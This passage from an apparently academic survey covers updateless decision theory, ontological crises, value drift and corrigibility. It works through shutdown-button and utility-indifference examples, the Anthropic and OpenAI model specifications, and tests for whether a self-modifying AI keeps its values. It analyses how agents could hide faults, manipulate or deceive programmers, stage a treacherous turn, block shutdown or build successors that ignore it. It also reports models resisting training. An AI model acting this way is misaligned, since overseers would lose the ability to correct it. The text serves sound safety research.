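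The proof also assumes that the agent has unlimited computation and can calculate expected utilities that contain its own expected utilities. Christiano's method for consistently assigning probabilities to statements about one's own probabilities might make this rigorous, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski would like to base a more realistic version on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and UDT would have the agent act forever on commitments that those beliefs recommend.

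### The cost of deciding in advance

A UDT agent acts on what it learns when, judging by its prior, it expects to gain by doing so. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate h, the chance of heads. It should then pay if 100 × (1 − h) is more than 10 × h, which means h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw.

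Critics object that UDT puts too much weight on the prior. If Omega comes back every week forever and asks for another $10 because of the same toss, a UDT agent keeps paying for the sake of a world it has long known doesn't exist. Its prior might also give some probability to a world whose inhabitants richly reward agents that turn down Omega's bargains in every other world. A UDT agent might then refuse Omega to earn that reward, even after learning that it is not in that world. An agent that updated on its evidence would stop caring about either world.

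The objection becomes more serious when several agents try to predict one another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight on. A driver who commits first may win, but if both commit, they will crash. Even thinking about the opponent can be a disadvantage, because it may lead a driver to give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it still knows very little.

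Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. Some defenders of UDT expect very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. But more intelligence would also make them better at outwitting each other, so coordination is far from certain.

### Keeping an open mind

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin offer a partial remedy for agents that commit before they have thought of every relevant possibility. In their version of Chicken, an agent faces a driver who predicts its policy perfectly. The agent loses 10 in a crash, 1 if it alone swerves, and nothing if the other driver swerves. It decides always to drive straight, expecting the other driver to predict this and swerve. When it sees the other driver coming straight on, it realizes for the first time that some drivers are reckless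 and never swerve.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan, while an open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had thought of reckless drivers, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If the prior probability of a reckless driver is r, always driving straight loses 10 × r on average, while swerving whenever the other driver drives straight loses 1, so the open-minded agent swerves if r is above 10%.

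A driver who isn't reckless can exploit this by driving straight to put the idea in the agent's mind. The open-minded agent then loses 1, while a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from such exploitation. They would accept occasional exploitation, because an agent that never allowed it would have to crash into the drivers who really are reckless.

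Nobody has shown that an open-minded agent would stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness took more computation, if it might lead to beliefs or preferences the agent doesn't now endorse, or if others treated closed-minded agents differently. Others might well do so, because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. A closed-minded agent would be much less likely to change back, since it ignores any new possibility that might give it a reason to.

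## Do values survive a change in how an AI understands the world?

An open-minded updateless agent can revise its plan when it thinks of a possibility it had missed, but it still knows which outcomes it wants. It is more disruptive for an agent to learn that the things its goal refers to don't exist, or don't exist in the form it assumed. The agent then has to decide what the goal means before it can pursue it, even though nobody has edited its utility function.

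### A goal in terms the agent no longer uses

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens to an agent's values when it changes its ontology, which is its model of what the world consists of. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each state in that model, so it may not be defined for a new one. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designers specified in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the old utility function then has nothing to apply to. This problem is called an ontological crisis.

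Designers could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the world itself, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. An agent could also keep its old ontology forever and describe every discovery in the old terms. Its goal would always apply, but its picture of the world might become increasingly confused.

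De Blanc's solution is a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's. The agent values a new state *s* by looking up the old state that it corresponds to:

new utility of *s* = U( φ(*s*) )

If φ maps a new state to several old ones, each with some probability, the new state's utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs. To find φ, a program also builds a map from old states to new ones and adjusts both maps until each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. It translates a state into the other model, predicts what an action would do there, and translates the result back. It also checks whether the two models predict similar sensor readings, but it doesn't use the names of the states.

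De Blanc tested this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The split does no harm because both inner squares were worth nothing to the agent. De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc" and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

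### Two floors and a landing

The split can matter in an even smaller case. Suppose the book-loving agent's designers gave it the simpler goal of having as many books as possible upstairs. In its old model, a book is either downstairs, worth 0, or upstairs, worth 1, and one trip moves a book from one to the other. The agent then discovers a landing halfway up and finds that each trip moves a book by only one stage.

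| New state | Old state it maps to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| Downstairs | downstairs | 0 |
| Landing | upstairs with probability p, otherwise downstairs | p |
| Upstairs | upstairs | 1 |

The old utility function doesn't determine p. If the agent has time for 1,000 trips before a flood, it can put 1,000 books on the landing and score 1,000p, or put 500 books upstairs and score 500. If p is above ½, the agent chooses the landing, and it loses all 1,000 books if the flood reaches them.

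De Blanc's criterion supplies a value for p, but that value is unrelated to why the designers wanted the books upstairs. If the agent has no sensor that distinguishes the floors, the criterion treats up and down alike and gives p = ½, so the two plans tie. Suppose instead that the agent has a light sensor, and that the ground floor is dark and the upper floor is bright. The closest match between the models then has p = 0 if the landing is dark and p = 1 if it is bright, so fitting a light bulb on a dark landing would change what the agent wants. The designers presumably wanted to keep the books away from water, but that reason was never part of the model, so no map between models can recover it.

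A map can also be too coarse. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, then finds that each position is made up of ten smaller ones. If φ maps each block of ten to the old position it came from, the agent values all ten equally and may stop as soon as it enters the last block. Most people would want it to keep going. But to value each small step forward, rather than only each new block, the agent needs a view about how its preferences should extend to new cases, and its designers may not have given it one.

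### Which concepts carry over?

Often the evidence for a new model also shows how to translate the old one. Physicists still talk about temperature after a century of quantum mechanics. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee this kind of survival. Take two well-separated parts of a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature. Temperature meets both conditions:

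- Once you know the temperature, the details of one part tell you nothing more about the details of the other.
- You can work out the temperature from either part alone.

Suppose another model makes the same predictions about the two parts and fully explains whatever they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that its variables must then determine the temperature, whatever else they describe. This is because the temperature can be worked out from either part alone, which makes it something the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions guarantee this result, and that if the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately.

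The theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about those parts, so it applies better to a new description of familiar facts than to a discovery like the landing, where the old model was wrong about what a trip does. It also doesn't show that the concepts people care about most meet the conditions. Yudkowsky points out that a concept whose boundary depends on general relativity becomes simple to describe for an AI that has learned the physics. If the boundary depends on value judgements, there may be no simple description however much the AI knows, so a concept like "harm" may be less likely than "temperature" to carry over to a new model.

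Developers mostly give language models their values in words, and the meanings of words can change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that widespread use of language models changes what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean in practice. For example, being helpful in a world full of AI-generated misinformation differs from being helpful in a world without it. The paper distinguishes this conceptual change from statistical changes, which retraining on new data can correct. That distinction seems too sharp, since new data could include people's latest judgements about what is helpful, although somebody would first have to notice that the old judgements were out of date.

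### Revising a commitment without making a mistake

People go through ontological crises too. *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God, finds that many old goals no longer make sense, and has to rebuild their preferences to fit a new view of the world. The philosopher John Rawls described a process that could guide such rebuilding. A person adjusts whichever of their general principles, particular judgements and background theories seems least secure, until they all support one another. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

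Suppose an agent holds the principle that all books matter equally, but also judges that in a flood it should save the only copy of a manuscript before the tenth copy of a telephone directory. When it notices the conflict, it can give up the principle and start to value rarity, or keep the principle and save whichever book is easier to reach. Either change resolves the conflict, and logic alone doesn't determine which to make. Two agents could therefore start with the same commitments, reason without error, and end up with different values.

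The argument for goal preservation doesn't cover this agent, which has no fixed standard for judging edits until the process has finished.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares training a language model to the process of reaching reflective equilibrium. The text a model first learns from corresponds to a person's initial judgements, and the human feedback that developers add later corresponds to more considered ones. Written guidelines correspond to background theories, and the model's resulting behaviour to its moral principles. The paper acknowledges that several equilibria may be equally coherent, so coherence alone doesn't show that a model has reached the intended one.

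### Would an AI reflect as people do?

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues much as Häggström does that a capable AI would judge its goals by its present preferences, so it might not repair flaws in them as some people hope. It would correct inaccurate predictions, because they get in the way of almost any goal, but it would see nothing wrong with wanting to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people who understand this don't usually decide to spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics.

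The supplement also predicts that reflection will magnify small differences. An AI that had an impulse towards curiosity but no fondness for it might replace the impulse with a calculation of how much each piece of information is worth. Human values also change in untidy ways. Someone who drives to the shop only for groceries may grow attached to the drive, and people once indifferent to the suffering of enslaved strangers have come to care about them. To end up where humans would, an AI would need to share both human values and the ways people revise them.

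This argument is persuasive for an AI whose preferences start out alien. How far it applies to language models is less clear, because they learn from human writing, including many accounts of people changing their minds. They may have picked up some of the ways people revise their views, though nobody knows whether those habits would last through long reflection. Designers could also have an AI learn its values from people instead of leaving it to work them out alone.

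### Letting goals change within limits

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that anyone could freeze the goals of an AI at or above human level. The AI's adaptable parts would work around its fixed ones, or the AI might persuade or bribe someone to change them. Human goals are also too ambiguous, and change too much, for a precise copy of them to be coherent. Goertzel would instead give the system a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change.

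One metagoal aims at stability. Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, let N be a fixed period, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The system tries to modify itself so that

d( G(t+N), G(t) ) < c × d( G(t), G(t−N) ), where c is less than 1.

Each change to the goals must be less than c times the size of the one before. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9, the later ones must be smaller than 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and all the changes together add up to less than 10. The goals therefore settle, but they may end up almost ten times as far from the original goals as they were after the first change. This assumes that nothing disturbs the system, and Goertzel expects random influences to keep the goals moving slightly.

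The other metagoal allows moderated evolution. In its simplest form, it limits the change in each period to a fixed amount k:

d( G(t+N), G(t) ) ≤ k

This would rule out a sudden reversal and might give people time to object. But after 100 periods the goals could be 100k away from where they started, so the rule doesn't prevent value drift, a gradual change in values that nobody chose. In Goertzel's more demanding version of this metagoal, the system searches through possible modifications, perhaps by simulating variants of itself. That would suit systems with far more computing power than they need for their ordinary work.

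Goertzel argues from fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a repeated process has a state it leaves unchanged, but he only sketches the proofs and lists several ways they could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal or find ways around it, rare shocks might outweigh its corrections, or the measure d might leave out something important. In the most flexible versions, the system may also revise d itself, so a change that is large under the current measure could count as small under a later one.

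### Counterfactual priority change

In 2024, it was unclear whether any of this mattered for language models, which didn't seem to be reasoning their way out of their training. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) described how it might start to matter as models took on longer tasks. An agent with a long task has a stack of goals, with its overall purpose at the top and its current step at the bottom. To plan well, it must sometimes step back and drop an approach that isn't working. They suggest a rule for when to step back, called counterfactual priority change. The agent does so if planning afresh from some level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would give it a different immediate priority.

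The rule helps with ordinary subgoals, but it applies to goals at every level, including the top. Suppose an agent follows its developers' wishes only because it has never examined that commitment. The better it gets at stepping back, the more likely it is to reconsider the commitment and drop it. The risk factors are therefore stepping back according to this rule and having high-level preferences that the agent would change on reflection.

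Lucassen and colleagues tested for the first by asking GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula only if they had to. They interrupted each solution at intervals to ask whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes just before it switched, as the rule predicts, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. This is weak evidence. Different wordings of the question gave quite different answers, and Lucassen and colleagues picked one arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that don't factor, but the examples they print do, such as 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, whose roots are 3 and 13.

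In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o chose repeatedly among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the models reliably settled on the best lever, and no GPT-4 version consistently outperformed the others.

The test of the second risk factor used the card game Dominion. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 compared pairs of cards from 50 random sets of six, and the researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked about one of its cycles, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep the cycle.

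Lucassen and colleagues read this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they consider them. But fewer cycles also mean fewer preferences that need changing, and the researchers admit that the result is hard to interpret. Making a ranking of cards consistent is also very different from giving up a commitment to people.

### What later models show

Later studies mostly confirm that preference cycles become rarer as models improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found fewer cycles in larger models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle on one set of questions. On a second set, the trend was weak and lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options in a particular position. *The Innate Economic Preferences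 of Language Models* (2026) scored models on transitivity, where 1 means no cycles. Scores ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models.

A model whose preferences contain no cycles may still lack a single settled set of values. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gradually made outcomes better or worse in the statements that models compared, and found the models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Whether a model reasoned before answering seemed to affect coherence more than its size did. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether inconsistent choices are random noise around a single ranking, and rejected that explanation for every model and dataset it tried. If a model has several rankings, the model might settle on any of them after reflection. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), which tested moral reasoning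 across different schools of ethics, models contradicted themselves at rates from almost zero to 78%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, queried each of 106 models about 150,000 times. Individual answers varied, but each model's answers clustered around a stable centre. A prompt or step-by-step reasoning could shift some values, but others shifted only with further training. Reflection may therefore change some of a model's values but not others.

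There is less evidence about which way deliberation moves a model's moral judgments. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only slightly more stable. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), deliberation tended to make models more honest when they faced a dilemma about deception. Often a model had already switched to the honest answer before it generated any reasoning, so the arguments it then wrote can't have caused the switch.

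## Can an AI keep its values and still accept correction?

People can stop today's AI systems and change them however they like. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues warn in *Corrigibility* (2015) that this may no longer be true once systems match or surpass human general intelligence, because an agent with the wrong goal has as much reason to protect it as an agent with the right one.

Suppose the designers of the book-loving agent also wanted it to rescue people from floods, but forgot to include this in its utility function. Even if the agent is intelligent enough to work out what they meant, it will resist the correction, because an agent that stops to rescue people saves fewer books. Everitt and colleagues' theorem that realistic agents keep their goals also applies to goals the designers regret, so the better an agent is at preserving its goals, the harder it is to correct a mistake in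 them. The agent also has a reason to hide the mistake by acting as its designers intended until they can no longer correct it, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
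- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The last requirement makes corrigibility reflectively stable, since it allows a corrigible agent to build only corrigible agents. Without it, the agent could stop meeting the other three requirements the first time it rewrote itself.

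Designers might try to prevent an agent from deceiving its programmers by adding penalties for deception to its utility function. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have an incentive to give its programmers false beliefs, and would search for ways to do so that didn't match the definition of deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to deceive its programmers.

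They study the problem through a shutdown button, the crudest form of correction, and list five conditions for the agent's utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause somebody else to.
4. It has an incentive to build successors and other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
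5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to what the person does.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't achieve this reliably. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the book-loving agent gets one unit of utility per book saved if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets a reward *r* for shutting down and less for carrying on. Left to themselves, the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button, and if they don't, the agent saves 900 books. It could instead spend some time hiding its faults, which would lower the chance to 10%, or misbehaving on purpose,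 which would raise it to 90%. Either would reduce the number of books it could save to 850. Its expected utilities are:

| What the agent does | *r* = 0 | *r* = 900 | *r* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the decision to the programmers | 450 | 900 | 1,450 |
| Hides its faults | 765 | 855 | 965 |
| Misbehaves on purpose | 85 | 895 | 1,885 |

The agent hides its faults if the reward is too low and misbehaves if it is too high. A reward of 900 works here, but only while the agent can expect to save about 900 books. If a burst pipe left only 500 books to save, misbehaving would score 855, while leaving the programmers alone would score only 700.

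Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that adjusts itself. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets a shutdown score, which is higher the more completely it stops, plus a compensating term *f*:

*f* = (utility it expects if nobody presses) − (shutdown score it expects if somebody does)

The compensation, *f*, depends on what the agent did before it learned whether anyone had pressed the button, and nothing it does afterwards can change it. If someone has pressed the button, the agent can then do better only by improving its shutdown score, so it shuts down. Before the agent learns this, each option is worth the same whether or not somebody presses, so it won't give up even one book to change the chance of a press. In the example, leaving the programmers alone is worth 900 and each form of manipulation is worth 850.

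### Why successors need not obey the button

Now suppose the agent is building a robot to help carry the books. Making the robot obey the button takes extra work, which reduces the number of books carried by one. If somebody presses the button, the shutdown score is 100 if everything stops and 0 if the robot keeps going.

| Robot | Utility if nobody presses | Shutdown score if somebody presses | Compensation *f* | Total if somebody presses |
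|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 899 | 100 | 799 | 899 |
| Ignores the button | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The agent builds the robot that ignores the button. Raising the score for a complete shutdown to a million wouldn't help, because the compensation would fall by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any progress toward its normal goal to avoid creating an uncontrollable successor, however much harm that successor would do as measured by the shutdown score. The same applies when the agent rewrites its own code.

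The fault lies in asking the agent to behave exactly as it would if it had only its normal goal, because such an agent has no reason to give up anything for a working button. The designers would have to decide how many books the agent should give up for one. If they set no limit, the agent might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the problem with successors, but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

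Their own version also gives the agent a strange way to avoid bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 from just watching the coin. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin landed heads, so the agent expects 10. If the button is pressed, the compensation gives it 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

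*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off. But an AI that couldn't reach its own switch might manipulate people into shutting it down, like the agent with a reward of 2,000. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

### Agents that learn their values

Designers who don't know how to write down the right goal could have the agent learn it from people. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a set of possible utility functions and a rule for estimating from its observations how likely each is to be right. Whether the agent has an incentive to keep learning depends on how it uses these probabilities.

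Suppose the book-loving agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants the books preserved and a 40% chance that the owner wants them lent out. Doing what the owner wants is worth 10, doing the other is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1. One design has the agent treat its best guess as its goal until the owner's answer replaces it. By that goal, preserving the books without asking is worth 10. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, because there is a 40% chance that the answer will make the agent lend the books out, which its current goal values at 0. The agent therefore prefers not to find out what its owner wants, for the same reason that other agents resist a change of goals.

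Dewey's agent instead treats the right utility function as something it doesn't yet know. Acting on its best guess is worth 6 and asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it asks. The same reasoning can apply to an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that a robot unsure of what a person wants has a reason not to disable the switch, if it expects the person to use it sensibly.

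Uncertainty doesn't always keep an agent open to correction. The agent in the example stops asking once it is more than 90% sure, because acting on its guess is then worth more than 9. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, but it makes an overconfident agent hardest to correct when it is confident and wrong.

The agent must also have nothing to gain by influencing the answer. If lending the books could score 20 and preserving them only 10, an agent that accepted any answer as true would have an incentive to talk its owner into saying "lend them".

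The learning rule must be right as well. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would resist attempts to stop it from drugging them, because it can learn what satisfies people but has no doubt that satisfaction is what it should learn about.

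### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Suppose such an agent might work for a short time, because somebody presses the shutdown button at noon, or for a long time. It prefers saving 110 books to saving 100 in a short run, and saving 600 to saving 500 in a long one, but it has no preference between any short run and any long run.

This differs from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between 100 books in a short run and 500 in a long one would prefer 110 in a short run to 500 in a long one, so a small bonus would make it want to be shut down. The bonus doesn't make Thornley's agent prefer the short run, so the designers don't need to calculate an exact compensation. But an agent with no preference about when it stops has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button unless its designers give it one.

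John Wentworth and David Lorell have raised the deeper objection that an agent with gaps in its preferences may benefit from committing itself to fill them. Suppose a coin is flipped. On heads, the agent is about to be stopped after saving 100 books, but can block the shutdown and save 600 in a long run. On tails, it is in a long run that will save 500, but can cut it short and save 110. If it commits in advance to interfering in both cases, it still has a 50% chance of a short run, but a short run now saves 110 books instead of 100, and a long run saves 600 instead of 500. The agent therefore has a reason to commit, and on heads it will then block its own shutdown. It is unclear how often a real system would face choices that pair up this neatly, but an agent that can rewrite itself could easily make such a commitment.

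### Would a nearly corrigible agent improve itself?

Paul Christiano is more optimistic about agents that are only approximately corrigible. He argues that such an agent wants to help people stay in control of it. Because those people would like it to be more corrigible, it helps them find and repair its remaining faults. An agent that starts close enough to corrigible would therefore become more so, whereas an agent with a wrong utility function has no such tendency to correct it.

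Yudkowsky doubts this, partly because deferring to people conflicts with the general reasoning habits that make an agent good at achieving goals. Whether an agent would help correct a fault also seems to depend on the fault. An agent that explains its plans clumsily may well help to fix that. But if it has a slightly wrong idea of what counts as manipulation, it may manipulate its programmers while sincerely trying to help them, and they may then approve of the fault. Nobody knows how far an agent can start from fully accepting correction and still move toward it, or whether training would put a model within that range.

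*Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) proposes giving foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, the single aim of empowering people to guide and correct them. A model with no other goal wouldn't have to weigh keeping the button working against saving books. But it would also have no values of its own to restrain it if the wrong people were in charge.

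Progress on the theory has been modest. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced prizes for about two dozen researchers, but Harms saw no huge leap in the past year's publications. The largest prize it describes, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a way to construct goals that accept updates, which Harms considers perhaps the clearest advance.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

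In experiments since 2024, some models have acted to protect their existing values from training. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents instructing their models to accept correction, though the companies differ on to what extent a model should have its own values.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They say that when its values conflict, Claude should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight before being ethical. Their reason is that training is still far from perfect, so any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to correct these before they spread. Claude should therefore accept oversight even when confident in its own reasoning. It may object through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in projects it finds abhorrent,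 but it may not lie or commit sabotage to resist correction.

Askell and colleagues still want Claude to have good values, and generally prefer cultivating judgement to imposing rules. They worry that narrow training can have broad effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about people's needs. They hope Claude will agree with the priority on oversight, which they think a good person in its position would accept. They intend this priority only for the current period of AI development, so a Claude that made it permanent would be going against their intent.

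On 29 October 2026, OpenAI added an explicit rule about correction to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its GPT models should behave. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the new version with the August version, which told models not to aim to escape shutdown but had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight. Under the new rule, GPT must remain corrigible because its judgement may be wrong even when it is confident. It must cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or stop it, but it may raise concerns through proper channels. No instruction in a conversation can override this rule.

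The rule also forbids GPT from interfering with human control of future models, a requirement similar to the condition on successors that utility indifference failed to meet. But writing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

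OpenAI gives the model's own judgement a smaller role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what people "really" want or what society should choose. GPT may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but should leave the decision to them. OpenAI adds in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean ruling on morality at a very broad level. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, and regrets that OpenAI has removed a section telling its models to love humanity.

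A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people consider OpenAI's approach safer because Anthropic is training its models to have long-term goals, which makes it easier for a model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. This fits the theory, in which an agent resists correction because of what it wants to happen later. A model that cares only about today's instructions has little reason to resist correction, but also little reason to refuse harmful instructions from somebody who seizes control of it.

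## How could anyone tell that an AI's values have stayed the same?

Accepting correction makes an AI safer only if people notice when it needs correcting. After an AI modifies itself, people have to judge whether the new version still has the values they approved, and no single check is enough to establish this.

### Predicting acts, outcomes and changes

In their 2014 book chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that an AI system that takes over a social function must meet the requirements people place on anyone who performs it. One requirement is being predictable to the people it governs. They compare this to the legal principle that judges follow past precedent whenever possible. Predictability matters even when methods keep improving and an engineer might see no point in tying future decisions to old ones, because people can write contracts only if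 they know how courts will enforce them.

People can't expect to predict particular decisions by a system more capable than its designers, even ones they care about, such as whether a bank will approve their loan. Deep Blue's programmers could predict that its moves would lead to a win, but not the moves themselves, because a program limited to moves they had thought of would have played no better than they did. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that people who verify a general AI will have to establish what it is trying to do, because they can't check its behaviour in every situation. This is harder in banking than in chess, because the rules of chess determine who has won, while no such rules determine whether a bank has treated its customers well.

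Predicting how a system will change is different from predicting what it will do now. A bank's program that looks up each applicant in a fixed table is predictable until it rewrites the table. A chess program that keeps improving its search becomes harder to predict move by move, but it may still try to win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted designs whose goals stay "predictable even after multiple iterations" of self-improvement. They thought designs based on probability theory and expected utility were more promising than evolutionary ones, though they acknowledged that this was controversial. Today's self-improving agents are closer to the evolutionary kind, because their developers keep the versions that score well.

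### Four tests of sameness

Suppose the book-loving agent has rewritten itself, and its owner wants to know whether it still values books. The owner could run any of these tests:

| Test | What it can detect | How values can change anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The goal's code is identical | an edit to the goal itself | other code changes what the goal refers to |
| A proof shows that some property still holds | any breach of that property | the property leaves out something important |
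| The verdicts on a fixed set of cases are the same | changes that affect those cases | the change affects only other cases |
| Conduct agrees with stated principles | lapses and false statements | principles and conduct change together |

Comparing an agent's code before and after a modification takes little effort, and it would reveal an edit that replaced "count the intact books" with "count the burnt ones". But if an edit to the agent's image recognition makes it mistake empty covers for books, it will protect empty covers even though the goal's code hasn't changed. An online post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, includes code that affects representation or interpretation among the parts where a bad edit could be catastrophic. Comparing code is even less useful for a language model. Its written instructions can stay the same while retraining changes how it responds to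 them, and comparing its weights would flag every round of training, whether harmful or not.

A proof can cover cases that nobody has thought of, but it establishes only the property it states. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks each of a network's outputs with a judge function and returns an acceptable default if the judge rejects one. As long as this filter stays in place and the network always finishes its computation, every output the system returns will pass the judge. The proof requires no other facts about the network, so it would still hold if retraining gave the network the opposite goal. The network might then find harmful outputs that the judge approves. Melo and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

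A fixed set of test cases can miss almost all of a system's errors. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) constructs a system whose version *t* handles cases 0 to *t* correctly and all later cases wrongly. Testers check cases 0 to *t* and find no errors. After the system modifies itself, they add one more case, and the new version passes too. This can continue forever, even though every version fails on infinitely many cases. Such a system is unlikely to arise by accident, but it shows that a perfect record on a growing test proves little by itself. A test that is also used to decide which versions to keep can do harm. Moser and colleagues show that if such a test is time-limited, measured performance can rise at every step while true performance falls.

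Comparing an agent's principles with its conduct tests its integrity at one moment, not whether its values have stayed the same. A rewritten agent that burns books and openly says that burning them is right passes this test. The owner would do better to compare the new version's conduct with the old version's principles, though vague principles such as "protect what is valuable" would fit almost any conduct.

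All these tests examine a system as it is now. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that evaluators should also check whether it can still learn from correction. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually edits itself to give corrections less weight. It stays just as competent, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. They propose measuring how much a limited correction changes the modified system's behaviour in cases other than those corrected. Their evidence so far is a small study with synthetic data.

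### What Rice's theorem rules out

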